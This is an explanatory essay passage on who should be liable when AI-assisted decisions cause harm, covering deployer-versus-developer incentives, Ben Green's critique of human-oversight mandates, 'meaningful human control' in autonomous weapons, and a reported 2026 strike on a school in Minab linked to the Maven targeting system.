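Even an excellent supervisor may be the wrong person to hold liable. The contractor in the yard can pay only $100,000 in damages, so catching 90 per cent of the errors saves the contractor an expected $9,000 a year, less than the $20,000 it costs. If the freight company had to pay for the injuries, catching those errors would save it an expected $90,000 a year. The company also decides how many trucks each person watches. Economic reasoning therefore often favours holding the deployer liable when the best precaution is better supervision, and the developer when it is a better machine.

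Courts rarely know $q$, which weakens the test. Developers who rely on supervision can measure $q$ more easily than an injured visitor can, which is a good reason to make them produce the evidence.

### When required oversight protects a bad system

Ben Green makes a related argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Second, the requirement makes faulty systems look acceptable, because officials can point to the human in charge, and agencies and vendors can blame that human when something goes wrong. One of his examples is a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a mistaken face-recognition match.

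Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it. The evidence does not show that oversight generally fails, since radiologists working with AI found more cancers in Sweden's MASAI trial. But the trial supports his remedy, because researchers tested the person and machine together instead of assuming the combination would work.

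Campaigners and governments debating autonomous weapons use the phrase "meaningful human control" for a similar idea. Definitions differ, but most require that a person understands the system and the situation, has time to decide, and can stop the action. A radiologist who looks at a marked spot on a scan can meet these conditions, but a contractor watching six trucks at once probably cannot. This standard is more useful for assigning blame than whether a person was present, because it depends on what that person could have done.

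Civil liability seldom reaches anyone in war, because governments and their forces have broad immunity from suits over combat. Responsibility falls on states, which owe reparation for unlawful attacks, and on commanders, who can be criminally responsible for war crimes they ordered or culpably failed to prevent. An honest mistake is usually not a war crime, so a disastrous strike may lead to no conviction. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, whose Maven system helped the military to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence,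 Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked in parallel, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent checking the school. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders cannot tell whether the person who approved the strike had meaningful control over it.
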